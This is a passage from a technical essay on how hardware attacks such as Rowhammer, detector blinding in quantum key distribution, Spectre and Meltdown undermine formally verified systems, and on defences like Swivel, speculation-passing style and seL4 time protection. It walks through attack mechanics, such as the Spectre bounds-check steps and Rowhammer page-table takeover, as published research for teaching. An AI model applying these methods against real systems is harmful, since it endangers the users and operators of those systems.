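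With Rowhammer, an attacker no longer had to wait for a fault. Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, each with a control wire called the wordline. To read anything in a row, the memory raises the voltage on the wordline, copies the whole row into a buffer and writes it back. The capacitors leak charge, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 64 milliseconds.

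Each time a wordline's voltage goes up and down, cells in nearby rows lose charge slightly faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This happens more easily in smaller, more tightly packed cells, because they hold less charge and interact more strongly.

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the most sensitive module, 139,000 accesses to one row were enough to flip a bit, and a program can make over a million between refreshes. In the worst case, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

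They also caused flips on ordinary Intel and AMD computers with a short loop that needs no special privileges. The loop reads two addresses in different rows of the same bank, a block of memory that can have only one row open at a time, and clears both from the cache so that the next reads go to memory again. The memory must repeatedly close one row to open the other. As a control, the team ran a loop that read only one address. The row stayed open and no bits flipped, so opening and closing rows caused the flips, not reading alone.

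According to Kim and colleagues, these errors violate the rules that reading must not change any data and that writing must change data only at the address written to. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim call the effect perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

### From flipped bits to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues expected that someone could turn their loop into an attack. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did so twice. They first escaped from Native Client, Google's sandbox for running untrusted machine code in a browser. Native Client checks code before running it and accepts only instruction sequences that cannot leave the sandbox. Seaborn and Dullien hammered memory that held accepted code until a bit flip changed which register a jump instruction used, which let them jump to instructions the checker had never approved. They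 could exploit 13% of the possible bit flips in the sequence they targeted. Greg Morrisett and colleagues had proved a checker for the 32-bit version correct in 2012. Seaborn and Dullien attacked the 64-bit version, which had no such proof, but a proof about the checker would not have covered code that changes after the check.

Their other attack gave an ordinary Linux program control of the whole computer. The processor finds each program's memory through page tables, which list the physical pages the program may use. The program looked for a memory cell that flipped reliably, then got the kernel to fill most of memory with the program's own page tables, placing one in the page that contained that cell. A flip there made an entry in the table point to a different physical page. Since page tables took up most of memory, that page was probably another of the program's page tables. The program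 could then edit that table to give itself access to all of memory.

Seaborn and Dullien found bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, though they cautioned that the sample was not representative. seL4 relies on page tables to keep programs apart, and its proof assumes the hardware works correctly.

### Why the defences did not end it

The first defence was error-correcting memory, which usually stores eight extra bits with every group of 64. It can correct one flipped bit per group and detect two, but three may pass unnoticed. In the worst module that Kim and colleagues checked for multiple flips, 181,856 groups had two flips, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. Govindavajhala and Appel had warned in 2003 that such codes protect against natural errors but not against an attacker who chooses where errors occur. In 2019 Lucian Cojocar and colleagues showed how an attacker could do this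 using a timing leak. Memory takes measurably longer to return data it has had to correct, so an attacker can find individual flips while the hardware repairs them and later trigger three in the same group.

Refreshing memory more often gives an attacker less time to cause a bit flip. After Seaborn and Dullien installed an update that probably increased one laptop's refresh rate, the time they needed for a flip rose from under five minutes to almost 40. To stop all errors in the most sensitive modules, Kim and colleagues would have had to refresh them nearly eight times as often as normal, which reduces speed and uses more power.

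Manufacturers therefore built memory that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, a method known as target row refresh. The detection circuit can track only a few rows, and manufacturers keep its design secret. Attackers responded by hammering many rows at once, or by accessing rows in irregular patterns, so that the circuit refreshes the neighbours of decoy rows instead of the rows under attack.

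Kim and colleagues had proposed a defence that has no tracker for an attacker to deceive. Each time a row opens, the memory refreshes its neighbours with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 for each neighbour, the chance that a neighbour goes without a refresh during 139,000 accesses is 0.999^139,000, or about 10^−60. But newer chips need only tens of thousands of accesses before a bit flips. At 20,000, the chance rises to about two in a billion, and an attacker can make many attempts every second, so designers have to raise the refresh probability as chips become more sensitive.

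### DDR5 and graphics memory in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Diego Meyer and colleagues announced Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on DDR5, the current standard for main memory. The attack times its accesses to match the memory's refreshes over thousands of refresh intervals, and corrects the timing when it slips. The researchers flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested, and took control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds.

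Defending against Rowhammer still reduces speed. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in October 2026 to protect against it, and ordinary users noticed the effects. Researchers have produced plenty of evidence that these attacks work, but nobody had reported a real one.

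Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors followed a similar course in little more than a year. *GPUHammer* (2025) hammered three Nvidia processors for 30 hours per memory bank and found eight bit flips on an A6000 and none on the other two. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia recommended error correction. *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) then accessed the attacking rows more often than the decoys and obtained 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics processors. Some were double and triple flips that error correction could not repair. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack gave full control of the host computer with error correction switched on.

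Memory can also fail to make a change that the model requires. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board that sits between a server and its DDR5 memory and drops chosen writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were new. The memory encryption that Intel and AMD use to protect cloud customers from the cloud's operator does not detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the team could forge the evidence customers use to check that a virtual machine is genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest operator has.

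### Putting faults into the model

Verifiers can add faults to the model as extra transitions, but they have to decide which faults to allow. In 2007 Frances Perry, David Walker and colleagues published a fault-tolerant typed assembly language. In their model, a fault can change a register, or an entry in the queue of pending writes, to any value. A program does each calculation twice, in separate registers. The first copy puts an address and a value in the queue, and the hardware writes the value to that address only if the second copy produces the same pair. A type checker checks that neither copy depends on the other.

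Perry and colleagues proved that after a single fault, every program that passes the type checker either produces the same output as a fault-free run or stops before it outputs anything wrong. The protection made programs take about 34% longer to run. But the theorem allows at most one fault in the whole run and none in main memory, which the team assumed error-correcting codes would protect. Those assumptions suit faults caused by stray particles but not Rowhammer, which causes many bit flips, all in main memory.

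Berger and Naseredini's draft *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, whose proofs they checked with the proof assistant Lean, starts from the model of memory instead. In an ordinary model, reading a location returns a value and leaves memory unchanged, but in theirs it returns a probability distribution over pairs of a value and a new memory, because the read may have flipped bits elsewhere. Writing returns a distribution over new memories. The rest of the programming language stays the same.

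For example, suppose x and y lie in neighbouring rows, and a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever. In the ordinary model x stays 1, but in the new one the probability that x is still 1 can fall with every pass through the loop.

The main theorem concerns a defence that keeps important data far apart in physical memory. It has three conditions:

- An access can flip bits only within a known set of nearby locations.
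- No location that the program uses lies in the set belonging to another, or in its own.
- The program uses no locations outside this protected layout.

Under these conditions, the program runs exactly as it would without Rowhammer, and it leaks only information it would have leaked anyway, such as a secret that the program itself copies into public memory.

The theorem holds for any flip rate. An access may corrupt every bit in the nearby set with certainty, so the designer doesn't need to know how sensitive a chip is. Berger and Naseredini assume that the chance of a flip depends only on the current access and contents of memory, but in real chips it also depends on how many accesses came before. They expect to be able to remove this assumption, which seems likely because their proof relies on where flips can occur, not on how probable they are.

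The protection therefore depends on where data physically sits in memory, which is hard to establish. Manufacturers don't publish how rows are laid out, chips move some rows to spare positions, and someone has to measure how far the disturbance reaches on each device. Attackers have already caused bit flips beyond the immediate neighbours. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) proposes defences against ColumnDisturb, a newer effect in which an open row disturbs cells that share its columns, some thousands of rows away. Berger and Naseredini's theorem would still hold for a larger set of nearby locations, but a layout that left only a few empty rows between data would no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

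A more detailed model could derive these distances from the physics of the chip, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro has proposed, but that physics is not settled. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) is an attempt to close the gap between Rowhammer experiments and physical models of the memory cells.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution gives two people, Alice and Bob, a shared secret key, and its security proofs allow an eavesdropper, Eve, to do anything that quantum mechanics permits. In the standard protocol, BB84, Alice sends single photons and encodes each bit in a photon's polarisation, using one of two bases (upright or diagonal) at random. Bob measures each photon in a random basis. They then announce their bases, keep the bits for which the bases matched, and compare a sample. If Eve measures every photon and sends a replacement, she picks the wrong basis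 half the time, and Bob's result is then random, so about a quarter of the bits they compare will be wrong. In 2000 Peter Shor and John Preskill gave a short proof that Alice and Bob can extract a secret key as long as the error rate stays below about 11%.

The proof assumes that Eve cannot control Bob's detectors. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that she can, on systems sold by ID Quantique and MagiQ. Each detector is a photodiode under such high voltage that a single photon sets off an avalanche of current, which the system registers as a click. Steady bright light lowers that voltage, so the detector no longer responds to single photons and clicks only when a pulse of light exceeds a threshold.

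Eve measures Alice's photon in a random basis, then sends Bob a bright pulse that encodes her result, with a power between T and 2T. If Bob chooses the same basis as Eve, all the light reaches one detector, which clicks and gives him her bit. If he chooses the other basis, the light splits evenly, each detector gets less than T, and neither clicks. Bob therefore records only bits that Eve knows, and she adds no errors. He misses half the pulses, but he expects to lose most photons in the fibre anyway.

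Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors, but did not steal a key. In 2011 Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues carried out the complete attack on a research system with a 290-metre fibre in Singapore and obtained the entire key unnoticed. The attack did not contradict Shor and Preskill's theorem, because the detectors did not behave as the theorem's model requires.

Manufacturers could add sensors to detect bright light, but that protects only against the attacks they know about. In 2012 Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a protocol that requires no assumptions about the detectors. In measurement-device-independent key distribution, Alice and Bob both send photons to a relay in the middle, which Eve may own. The relay measures each pair of photons jointly and announces the result. When Alice and Bob have used the same basis, they can work out from the result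 whether their bits are equal or opposite, and one of them flips his bits where necessary to match. The joint measurement does not reveal the bits. If the relay measures the photons separately to learn them, or lies about the result, errors appear in the sample that Alice and Bob compare. They don't have to trust the relay because they check its results, as the RSA signer checks his signature.

They still have to trust their light sources. The proof assumes that each source emits the states in the model and that nothing else reveals which state it emitted. Eve could shine light into a source and read its settings from the reflection, so builders add filters and isolators to block her. The proof also requires random choices she cannot predict, messages she cannot forge, and computers that do not leak the key.

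Fully device-independent protocols remove the need to trust the sources too, by testing for correlations that only quantum entanglement can produce. In 2022 David Nadlinger and colleagues used one to generate a 95,628-bit key in about eight hours, between two ions two metres apart. Even these protocols assume that no secret information leaves Alice's and Bob's laboratories by a route Alice and Bob don't know about.

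## Spectre and speculative execution, from 2018

Unlike Rowhammer, the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in January 2018, reveal secrets without making the computer produce wrong results. Both rely on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions on a guess and discards their results if the guess was wrong. Paul Kocher, who had published the timing attack on RSA in 1996, presented Spectre with his colleagues in *Spectre Attacks* (2018). It works on processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, which are in billions of devices.

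Earlier timing attacks could reveal only data that a program was processing during normal execution, so programmers could concentrate on protecting cryptographic code. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) points out that Spectre leaks information from computations that should never have happened. The attack therefore puts everything in a program's memory at risk, including data that no running code is using.

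### Reading past the end of an array

Fetching data from main memory takes a processor far longer than running an instruction. If a program has to test a value that hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier ones and carries on. Suppose a program contains this code:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[64 * data[x]];
```

The test prevents reads past the end of `data`, which is 16 bytes long. An attacker can choose `x`, and a secret byte with the value 83 lies 1,000 bytes after the start of the array.

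1. The attacker runs the code many times with x below 16. The branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a test will go, comes to expect that x is in range.
2. He clears `length` and `table` from the cache, then runs the code with x = 1,000.
3. While the processor waits for `length` to arrive from main memory, it guesses that x is in range and reads `data[1000]`. This is the secret byte, 83.
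4. It multiplies 83 by 64 and reads that position in `table`, which brings one line of `table` into the cache. A line holds 64 bytes, so each possible value of the secret has its own line.
5. `length` arrives and the guess turns out to be wrong. The processor discards both values it has read and continues as if it had never passed the test, but the line stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 lines. Line 83 is the fast one.

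He can then choose another x and read the next byte.

### Why the processor conforms to its specification

The instruction set architecture, which is the documented behaviour of a processor's instructions, requires that the second line of the code have no effect when x is out of range. The processor met this requirement, because it held the two values internally until it could check its guess, and y never changed. The architecture leaves the contents of the cache largely unspecified so that manufacturers can design caches as they like. A proof that the program never reads beyond the array therefore still holds for the architecture.

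Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, express this mathematically. Let R be a function that maps a complete state of the processor, including its caches and predictors, to the part a programmer can see. The processor is correct if, whenever the documented machine can go from a visible state s to a visible state s′, the real one can go from a state that R maps to s to a state that R maps to s′. Many complete states map to the same s′. In the example, the processor could end in any of 256 of them, one for each value of the secret, and all would count as correct. The definition also lets the real machine take any number of steps, so it allows the timing differences that the attacker measures.

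Modelling the cache is not enough to rule out Spectre. Murray and van Oorschot consider a bounds check like the one above and the claim that it can change only the parts of the cache that can hold its own variables and array. One could prove this claim using a model that includes the cache but leaves out speculative execution. They write that it would have been unwise to believe the claim about a real processor from 3 January 2018 onwards. They add that a model with speculation might still be incomplete.

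Because the processor discards its speculative results, Spectre can read memory but not change it, so it threatens secrecy but not integrity.

### How Meltdown differs

In the Spectre example, the secret byte was in the program's own memory, so the hardware allowed the program to read it. Only the program's own test was meant to prevent the read. Meltdown, by contrast, bypasses a check that the hardware makes.

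When Meltdown was discovered, operating systems commonly kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space, but marked it so that a program trying to read it got an error instead of the data. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) describes what happened inside vulnerable processors. The processor fetched the forbidden byte while it was still checking permission, and passed it to the next instruction, which used it to choose a position in an array. The check then failed and the processor raised the error, but the part of the array at that position was already in the cache. Meltdown could read kernel memory at about 500 kilobytes per second.

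Here too the visible results were correct, since the program never received the byte in a register. But the processor had forwarded data it should have withheld, which a manufacturer can prevent by designing the processor to check permission first. Spectre is harder to remove because the processor cannot distinguish an `if` that protects a secret from any other `if`.

Other late checks caused similar leaks. On some Intel processors, a program's floating-point registers were not restored until the program used them. The program could briefly compute with the previous program's values before the processor detected that the registers were out of date.

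### What happened to seL4

Version 9.0.0 of seL4, released on 11 April 2018, added defences against Meltdown and Spectre (seL4, 2018). To stop Meltdown on 64-bit x86 processors, the kernel uses separate page tables and a small window of kernel memory through which programs enter and leave the kernel. Builders can switch this off for processors without the flaw. Another change protects the kernel against Spectre on x86. A feature table from seL4 lists neither defence as verified, and at that time it did not list the 64-bit x86 kernel as verified either.

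The release notes describe precautions and do not report an actual attack on seL4. The original confidentiality theorem was about ARM processors, and ARM reported that some of its products were vulnerable to speculative attacks. As with earlier timing leaks, the theorem remained true. Meltdown affects the assumption about hardware more directly than Spectre does, because a vulnerable processor lets a program learn the contents of memory that it is forbidden to read, even if the kernel has set up its page tables correctly.

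According to Sison (2026), the effort to prove that seL4 enforces time protection relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

### Type safety in the browser

*Spectre Attacks* lists other protections whose assumptions speculation violates, including process separation, containers, and existing countermeasures to cache-timing attacks. Languages that keep untrusted code away from secrets by checking types and array bounds were especially exposed. Chrome relied on such checks in V8, the program it used to run JavaScript from web pages.

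McIlroy and colleagues found that an attacker can get around type checks as well as bounds checks. Suppose objects of type A contain a pointer where objects of type B contain an integer. The attacker calls a function repeatedly with A objects, so that the processor predicts the code for A will run, and then calls it with a B object containing an integer the attacker has chosen. The processor starts running the code for A, which treats that integer as an address and reads from it.

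The researchers call the result a universal read gadget, a procedure that passes every type check and can read any bit in the memory of its process. They built such gadgets in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in browsers and on servers. The C++ version read over a kilobyte per second with 99.99% accuracy. The JavaScript version, which had only a coarse clock, still read over 10 bytes per second. In 2003, Govindavajhala and Appel had needed a flipped bit to defeat type safety, but these gadgets work on hardware with no faults.

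Making the clock coarser does little to prevent timing attacks. A read from the fastest cache takes about 3 cycles, and one from the next level about 12. At 3 billion cycles per second, the difference is 3 nanoseconds, while a typical clock in a programming language has steps of 1,000 nanoseconds. But an attacker can set up and repeat the same fast or slow read a few hundred times, until the total difference exceeds one step. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that repetition works for nearly every optimisation, because an optimisation that stopped helping after a fixed number of uses would do little for a long program.

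Researchers also tried to stop the leaks in software. An index mask multiplies the index by 1 if it is in range and by 0 if it isn't, so even a mispredicted read stays inside the array. A more general method keeps a "poison" value in a register and multiplies the address of every read by that value, which starts at 1 and becomes 0 whenever the program detects that it is on the wrong side of a branch.

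The researchers sketched a proof that this method works. Before any misprediction, the program reads only what it would have read anyway. After one, the poison is 0, so every read goes to address 0, which they assume holds no secret. However, their model for this proof includes mispredicted conditional branches but not two other kinds of speculation:

- **Wrong jump targets.** Some Intel processors remember only the lower 32 bits of a jump's address, so a jump in the attacker's code can set the prediction for a different jump in the victim's. The attacker can send the processor into the middle of other code, past the instructions that would have updated the poison.
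- **Outdated reads.** A processor may guess that a read does not depend on an earlier write that is still unfinished, and return the old contents of memory. The attacker can arrange for the old contents to be an integer of his choice where the program expects a pointer.

Mcilroy and colleagues write that the attack that relies on reading outdated values "defeats everything we could think of". To deal with it in just one part of V8's compiler, they would have had to redesign the machine code generator.

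The defences they did build slowed V8 down on Octane, a set of JavaScript tests:

| Defence | Attack addressed | Cost on Octane |
|---|---|---|
| Fence at every branch, which makes the processor wait | Mispredicted conditional branches | 2.8 times as slow |
| Retpoline, a replacement for jumps with variable targets | Wrong jump targets | 1.52 times as slow |
| Index masking | Array bounds checks | 10% |
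| Poisoning | Bounds and type checks | 19% |

A compiler that preserves only a program's visible results may also remove the masks, because without a misprediction they multiply by 1, which changes nothing. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that unintentionally removed some of the defences. A proof that such a compiler preserves the documented behaviour of programs would not have ruled this out.

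Chrome's developers shipped some of these measures in 2018 but later moved pages from different websites into separate processes, so that a page able to read all of its own process's memory would find no other site's secrets there. They now relied on the hardware rather than the language for secrecy. Others responded more slowly. Naseredini, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Programming Languages and Their Execution Environments for Spectre Attacks*, examined 42 compilers and interpreters and found that 26 had no defence against any form of Spectre. They also demonstrated attacks on code from 11 that were not previously known to be affected.

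### A sandbox designed to withstand Spectre

Cloud companies can't always give each customer a separate process, so some run many customers' WebAssembly programs in one. They rely on software fault isolation, in which a compiler adds checks that confine each program to its own memory. Shravan Narayan and colleagues designed the compiler *Swivel* (2021) to preserve this isolation during speculative execution. They said its stricter versions eliminated Spectre altogether.

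A year later, three of Swivel's designers and two other researchers re-examined it in *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing* (Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2022), which defined two properties that such a sandbox needs. Breakout security means that a malicious program can't read outside its own memory. Formally, if two starting states differ only outside the sandbox's memory, the program loads the same values in both, even when the processor mispredicts. Poisoning security means that an attacker can't use misprediction to make a victim's program leak its own secrets. If two runs look the same to an observer when the processor executes them in order, they must also look the same under speculation.

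Swivel divides a program into blocks, each with a single jump at its end. Within a block, the compiler limits every variable memory offset to the size of the sandbox and keeps the sandbox's starting address in a register that the program can't alter. A block that runs from its beginning therefore can't read outside the sandbox. To prove breakout security, Cauligi and colleagues needed only to show that every jump, including a mispredicted one, lands at the beginning of a block.

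This holds for both of Swivel's designs, for different reasons. Swivel-SFI, which runs on existing processors, replaces ordinary branches with jumps to computed addresses and clears the record of past jump targets on entering the sandbox. The argument for its security depends on the processor afterwards predicting only targets that the same jump has legitimately had before. Swivel-CET uses an Intel extension that lets computed jumps land only on specially marked instructions, even during speculation, and keeps a protected copy of return addresses. The argument for its security depends on the extension working as Intel describes.

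Swivel-SFI protects less well against poisoning. The processor can still mispredict a bounds check in a victim's program and leak a secret, because clearing the branch predictor's record does not make its next prediction correct. Swivel's designers had claimed only that an attacker can't force a misprediction, so any leak would depend on chance. Cauligi and colleagues could not test that claim, because their definitions do not distinguish between an attacker who causes mispredictions and one who waits for them.

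Swivel-CET gives each block a label. Before a jump, the program calculates the label of the block it should reach, then compares it with the label of the block it actually reaches. If they differ, the program replaces the starting addresses of its memory areas with an unreadable address, so later memory accesses reveal nothing. But a secret may already be in a register when the misprediction happens. If the program then branches on that secret, an attacker who can detect which branch it took learns something about the secret. Cauligi and colleagues could therefore prove poisoning security only against an attacker who sees nothing but the data cache.

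Swivel's model lets the processor mispredict branches, jumps and returns, but it assumes that every read returns the latest value written, so it leaves out the outdated reads that had defeated Chrome's developers. Test programs took between 3.3% and 240.2% longer to run under the stricter versions of Swivel, depending on the design and the program. Under the versions that use randomisation only to make attacks less likely, they took at most 10.3% longer. Even the stricter versions slowed programs far less than fences did.

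### Constant-time code that leaks

Cryptographers had proved programs constant-time with models that execute instructions in order. In such a model, an observer sees the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, give a short program that is constant-time in such a model but leaks under misprediction. In simplified notation:

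```
a[5] = secret
i = 0
while i < 10:
    a[i] = public
    i = i + 1
v = a[5]
memory[v] = 0
```

The program stores a secret in an array, uses a loop to overwrite the whole array with a public value, then reads position 5 into a variable v and uses v as an address. When the instructions run in order, v is always the public value. The loop always runs ten times and no address depends on the secret, so the program is constant-time.

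If an attacker has trained the predictor to expect that the loop is over, the processor skips the loop, reads the secret from position 5 and accesses memory using the secret as the address. It later detects the error and runs the loop, but the access has already affected the cache. The proof that the program is constant-time is correct, but its model has no run in which the last two lines execute before the loop overwrites the secret.

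### Predictions as an input

In 2020 Sunjay Cauligi and others extended the constant-time rule to runs like this. A program is speculatively constant-time if an observer sees the same thing for any two inputs that differ only in their secrets, whatever the processor predicts. If c is the program, i₁ and i₂ are the inputs, and d is a list of predictions, the requirement is that

Obs(c, i₁, d) = Obs(c, i₂, d) for every d.

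The definition lets the attacker choose every prediction and puts no limit on how many instructions the processor runs after a wrong one. Real processors do have a limit, and a program that passes is safe whatever that limit is. But both runs use the same list d, so the definition does not cover a processor whose predictions depend directly on the secret.

Researchers have built more than 25 tools to check programs for leaks under speculation, many by adapting tools for ordinary constant-time code. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found a way to use the ordinary tools unchanged. Their speculation-passing style rewrites a program so that the predictions become one more input. The example above turns into this:

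```
a[5] = secret
i = 0
reveal (i < 10)
while next(predictions):
    a[i] = public
    i = i + 1
    reveal (i < 10)
v = a[5]
memory[v] = 0
```

The loop no longer depends on i. At each pass, the program takes the next item from the list of predictions and continues if it is "true". The instruction `reveal` shows the observer the result of the original test, because a real processor leaks this result when it checks its prediction. If the list begins with "false", the program skips the loop, v is the secret, and the last line uses it as an address. This leak now occurs without speculation, so an ordinary constant-time checker can find it.

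The main theorem is that a program is speculatively constant-time if and only if its rewritten version is constant-time. An observer's views of the two versions correspond exactly, except that the rewritten version also reveals each prediction. The predictions are the same in both of the runs being compared, so revealing them neither creates nor hides a difference between the runs. Because the theorem holds in both directions, the rewriting produces no false alarms and misses no leaks that the model can express.

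A fence after every branch repairs the example but is slow. Selective speculative load hardening, which several cryptographic libraries use, is faster. It needs a fence at the start and a flag that records misprediction. After the loop, the program sets the flag if i is not 10, then replaces v with 0 if the flag is set. This resembles Chrome's poisoning, but the programmer protects only the values that could leak. In the rewritten program, a list that skips the loop leaves i at 0, which sets the flag, so the last line uses address 0 instead of the secret.

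Arranz-Olmos and colleagues tested their method on 16 small vulnerable programs written by Kocher, along with a version of each that used index masks and another that used a flag. Of the 48 programs, 19 were insecure, including three with masks. The researchers rewrote the programs by hand and proved the 29 secure ones safe with the proof assistant EasyCrypt. The method's theorem is exact, but an automatic tool that uses it can still miss an attack. Two such tools, Binsec/Rel and ctgrind, found the leak in each of Kocher's originals but missed it in the three insecure masked versions. Binsec/Rel explored runs only up to a fixed length, and ctgrind tried predictions at random. When the researchers supplied the right predictions, ctgrind found those leaks too.

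They also verified TLS code that copies a message's authentication tag, early versions of which were vulnerable to Lucky Thirteen. The code reads from a secret position in a block of memory, so it is not constant-time by the strict rule. The block starts at a multiple of 64, say 64k, and the secret offset r is between 0 and 63. An observer who can see only which 64-byte cache line the program uses sees ⌊(64k + r)/64⌋ = k for every r. The researchers proved that this remains true when the processor mispredicts. The proof does not cover an observer who can distinguish positions within a line.

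An extended version of the method also covers outdated reads. It models memory as keeping every value written to an address, and the list of predictions determines which one a read returns. The usual defence against such reads is a fence, which slows the program considerably, or a processor setting that turns this kind of speculation off. The method does not cover wrongly predicted jump targets or return addresses, or instructions executed out of order. For jump targets and return addresses, programmers mostly rely on compilers that restructure the code, but have no proof that the result is secure.

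### A stricter definition of a correct processor

Walter and colleagues propose changing the definition of a correct processor instead of checking each program for leaks. They add to the instruction set an imaginary instruction that reports whether a given address is in the cache. For addresses the program may use, the specification allows either answer at any time, so manufacturers can still design caches as they wish. For all other addresses, the answer must be "no".

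A processor vulnerable to Meltdown breaks this rule. When it fetches a forbidden byte, it can bring the byte's address into the cache, and the imaginary instruction then returns "yes". No run of the specification contains that result, so a single such run shows that the processor is incorrect.

The rule doesn't exclude Spectre, because the program in a Spectre attack is allowed to use the address it reads. For Spectre, Walter and colleagues needed a second definition, which uses further imaginary instructions so that the specification allows any policy for fetching data early or removing it from the cache. They argue that a single specification for both results and leaks is better than a separate proof of secrecy, since nobody would want a processor that leaks no secrets but computes incorrectly.

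Walter and colleagues have so far applied their definitions to small models of an instruction set and a processor, which they tested automatically for violations. Commercial processors generally have no formal specification, and they expect that agreeing on one will take significant effort.

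## Writing timing and speculation into the model, from 2018

Spectre and Meltdown gave verifiers a strong reason to include hidden hardware state in their models, but manufacturers don't publish most of the details. Researchers have found two main ways to work without those details. With time protection, an operating system stops programs from affecting each other's timing, whatever the programs do. A leakage contract formally states what a processor may reveal about a program as it runs, and engineers can check hardware and software against it separately.

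### Time protection in seL4

Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser built time protection into an experimental version of seL4 and described it in *Time Protection*. The technique requires the operating system either to divide hidden state between programs or to reset it before another program runs. The kernel can divide the large caches by cache colouring, as in the 2014 experiments. It can't divide the small caches inside a processor core, the translation buffer or the branch predictors, so it flushes them, which resets them to a fixed state.

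The flush can leak information too. It writes modified data back to main memory, so it takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore pads each switch to its worst-case time. On the team's Intel machine, the next program started 58.8 microseconds after the timer interrupt, even if the kernel had finished earlier.

Programs also share the kernel, whose code and data occupy parts of the cache. In one experiment, the team coloured the programs' memory but had them share one kernel. A sender made one of three requests to the kernel, or none, and a receiver measured the effect on the cache. This channel leaked 395 bits per second. The team then gave each partition its own copy of the kernel, in its own coloured memory, and the leak practically disappeared. The copies still share a little data, such as the scheduler's queues. The kernel reads all of this data at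 every switch, so that later access times don't depend on what the previous program did.

Interrupts create another channel, because a program can set a device to interrupt during another program's turn. To prevent this, the kernel blocks all interrupts except the timer's and those that belong to the current partition.

The team measured how much information each observation carried when two programs took turns on one core. The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit. The numbers in brackets are the highest values the team considered consistent with no leak, given the limited number of samples.

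| Shared state | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | ARM, unprotected | ARM, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Translation buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
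| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

On the ARM chip, time protection left no measurable leak. On the Intel chip, a substantial leak remained through the second-level cache, although the kernel had coloured that cache. The team suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data a program is likely to need soon. When they switched it off, the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the limit of 4.1.

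Time protection has little effect on performance. A switch between partitions took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3% of a ten-millisecond time slice, compared with less than two microseconds without it. Dividing the cache slowed most of the test programs by less than 2%.

### Missing instructions and fence.t

Intel's processors had a slow instruction that flushed every level of cache, but none that flushed only the first level. The kernel therefore pushed out the old contents by reading through a block of memory as large as the data cache and following a chain of jumps through another block. Whether this removes everything depends on how the processor chooses which data to replace, which Intel does not document. Ge and her colleagues called the method brittle and potentially incomplete.

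Ge later found that the problem was widespread. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel and ARM processors Ge examined had no way to flush many parts of the core's hidden state. In some cases she couldn't switch the feature off either, so some channels were impossible to close. None of the processors had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time, but waiting in software worked well in her measurements.

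Workarounds that perform well in measurements can be hard to verify. One such workaround is to read shared data into the cache before each switch. Sison reports that his group found it infeasible to prove that this works without an accurate model of how every cache replaces its contents. Manufacturers are more likely to provide a flush instruction than to publish such a model.

The group has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a hardware platform that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Its `fence.t` instruction flushes all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a time set by the operating system. Cheshire also has a large cache that the operating system can divide into partitions of different sizes, which it can flush one at a time.

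### The Isabelle proof

To prove time protection, verifiers first had to define it. The 2013 confidentiality theorem for seL4 was unsuitable because it lets a program that may receive information from another learn anything the sender can read, which would include the contents of the sender's cache once the model includes caches. In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues give the example of a web browser that handles passwords and may reach the network only through a trusted encryption program. The browser must be able to send data to the encryption program without leaking passwords to it through timing, because the encryption program might accidentally pass them on to the network.

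Sison and colleagues therefore defined a property that permits communication through memory but not through hidden state. Their model does not distinguish between caches, predictors and prefetchers. It has only two kinds of hidden state, one that the operating system can flush and one that it can divide. It also includes a clock that only the running program can read. In the model, a switch between programs has four steps:

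1. The operating system flushes the parts of the divided cache that its own shared data may have affected.
2. It flushes all the state that it can't divide.
3. It makes the next program the current one.
4. It waits until a time fixed in advance.

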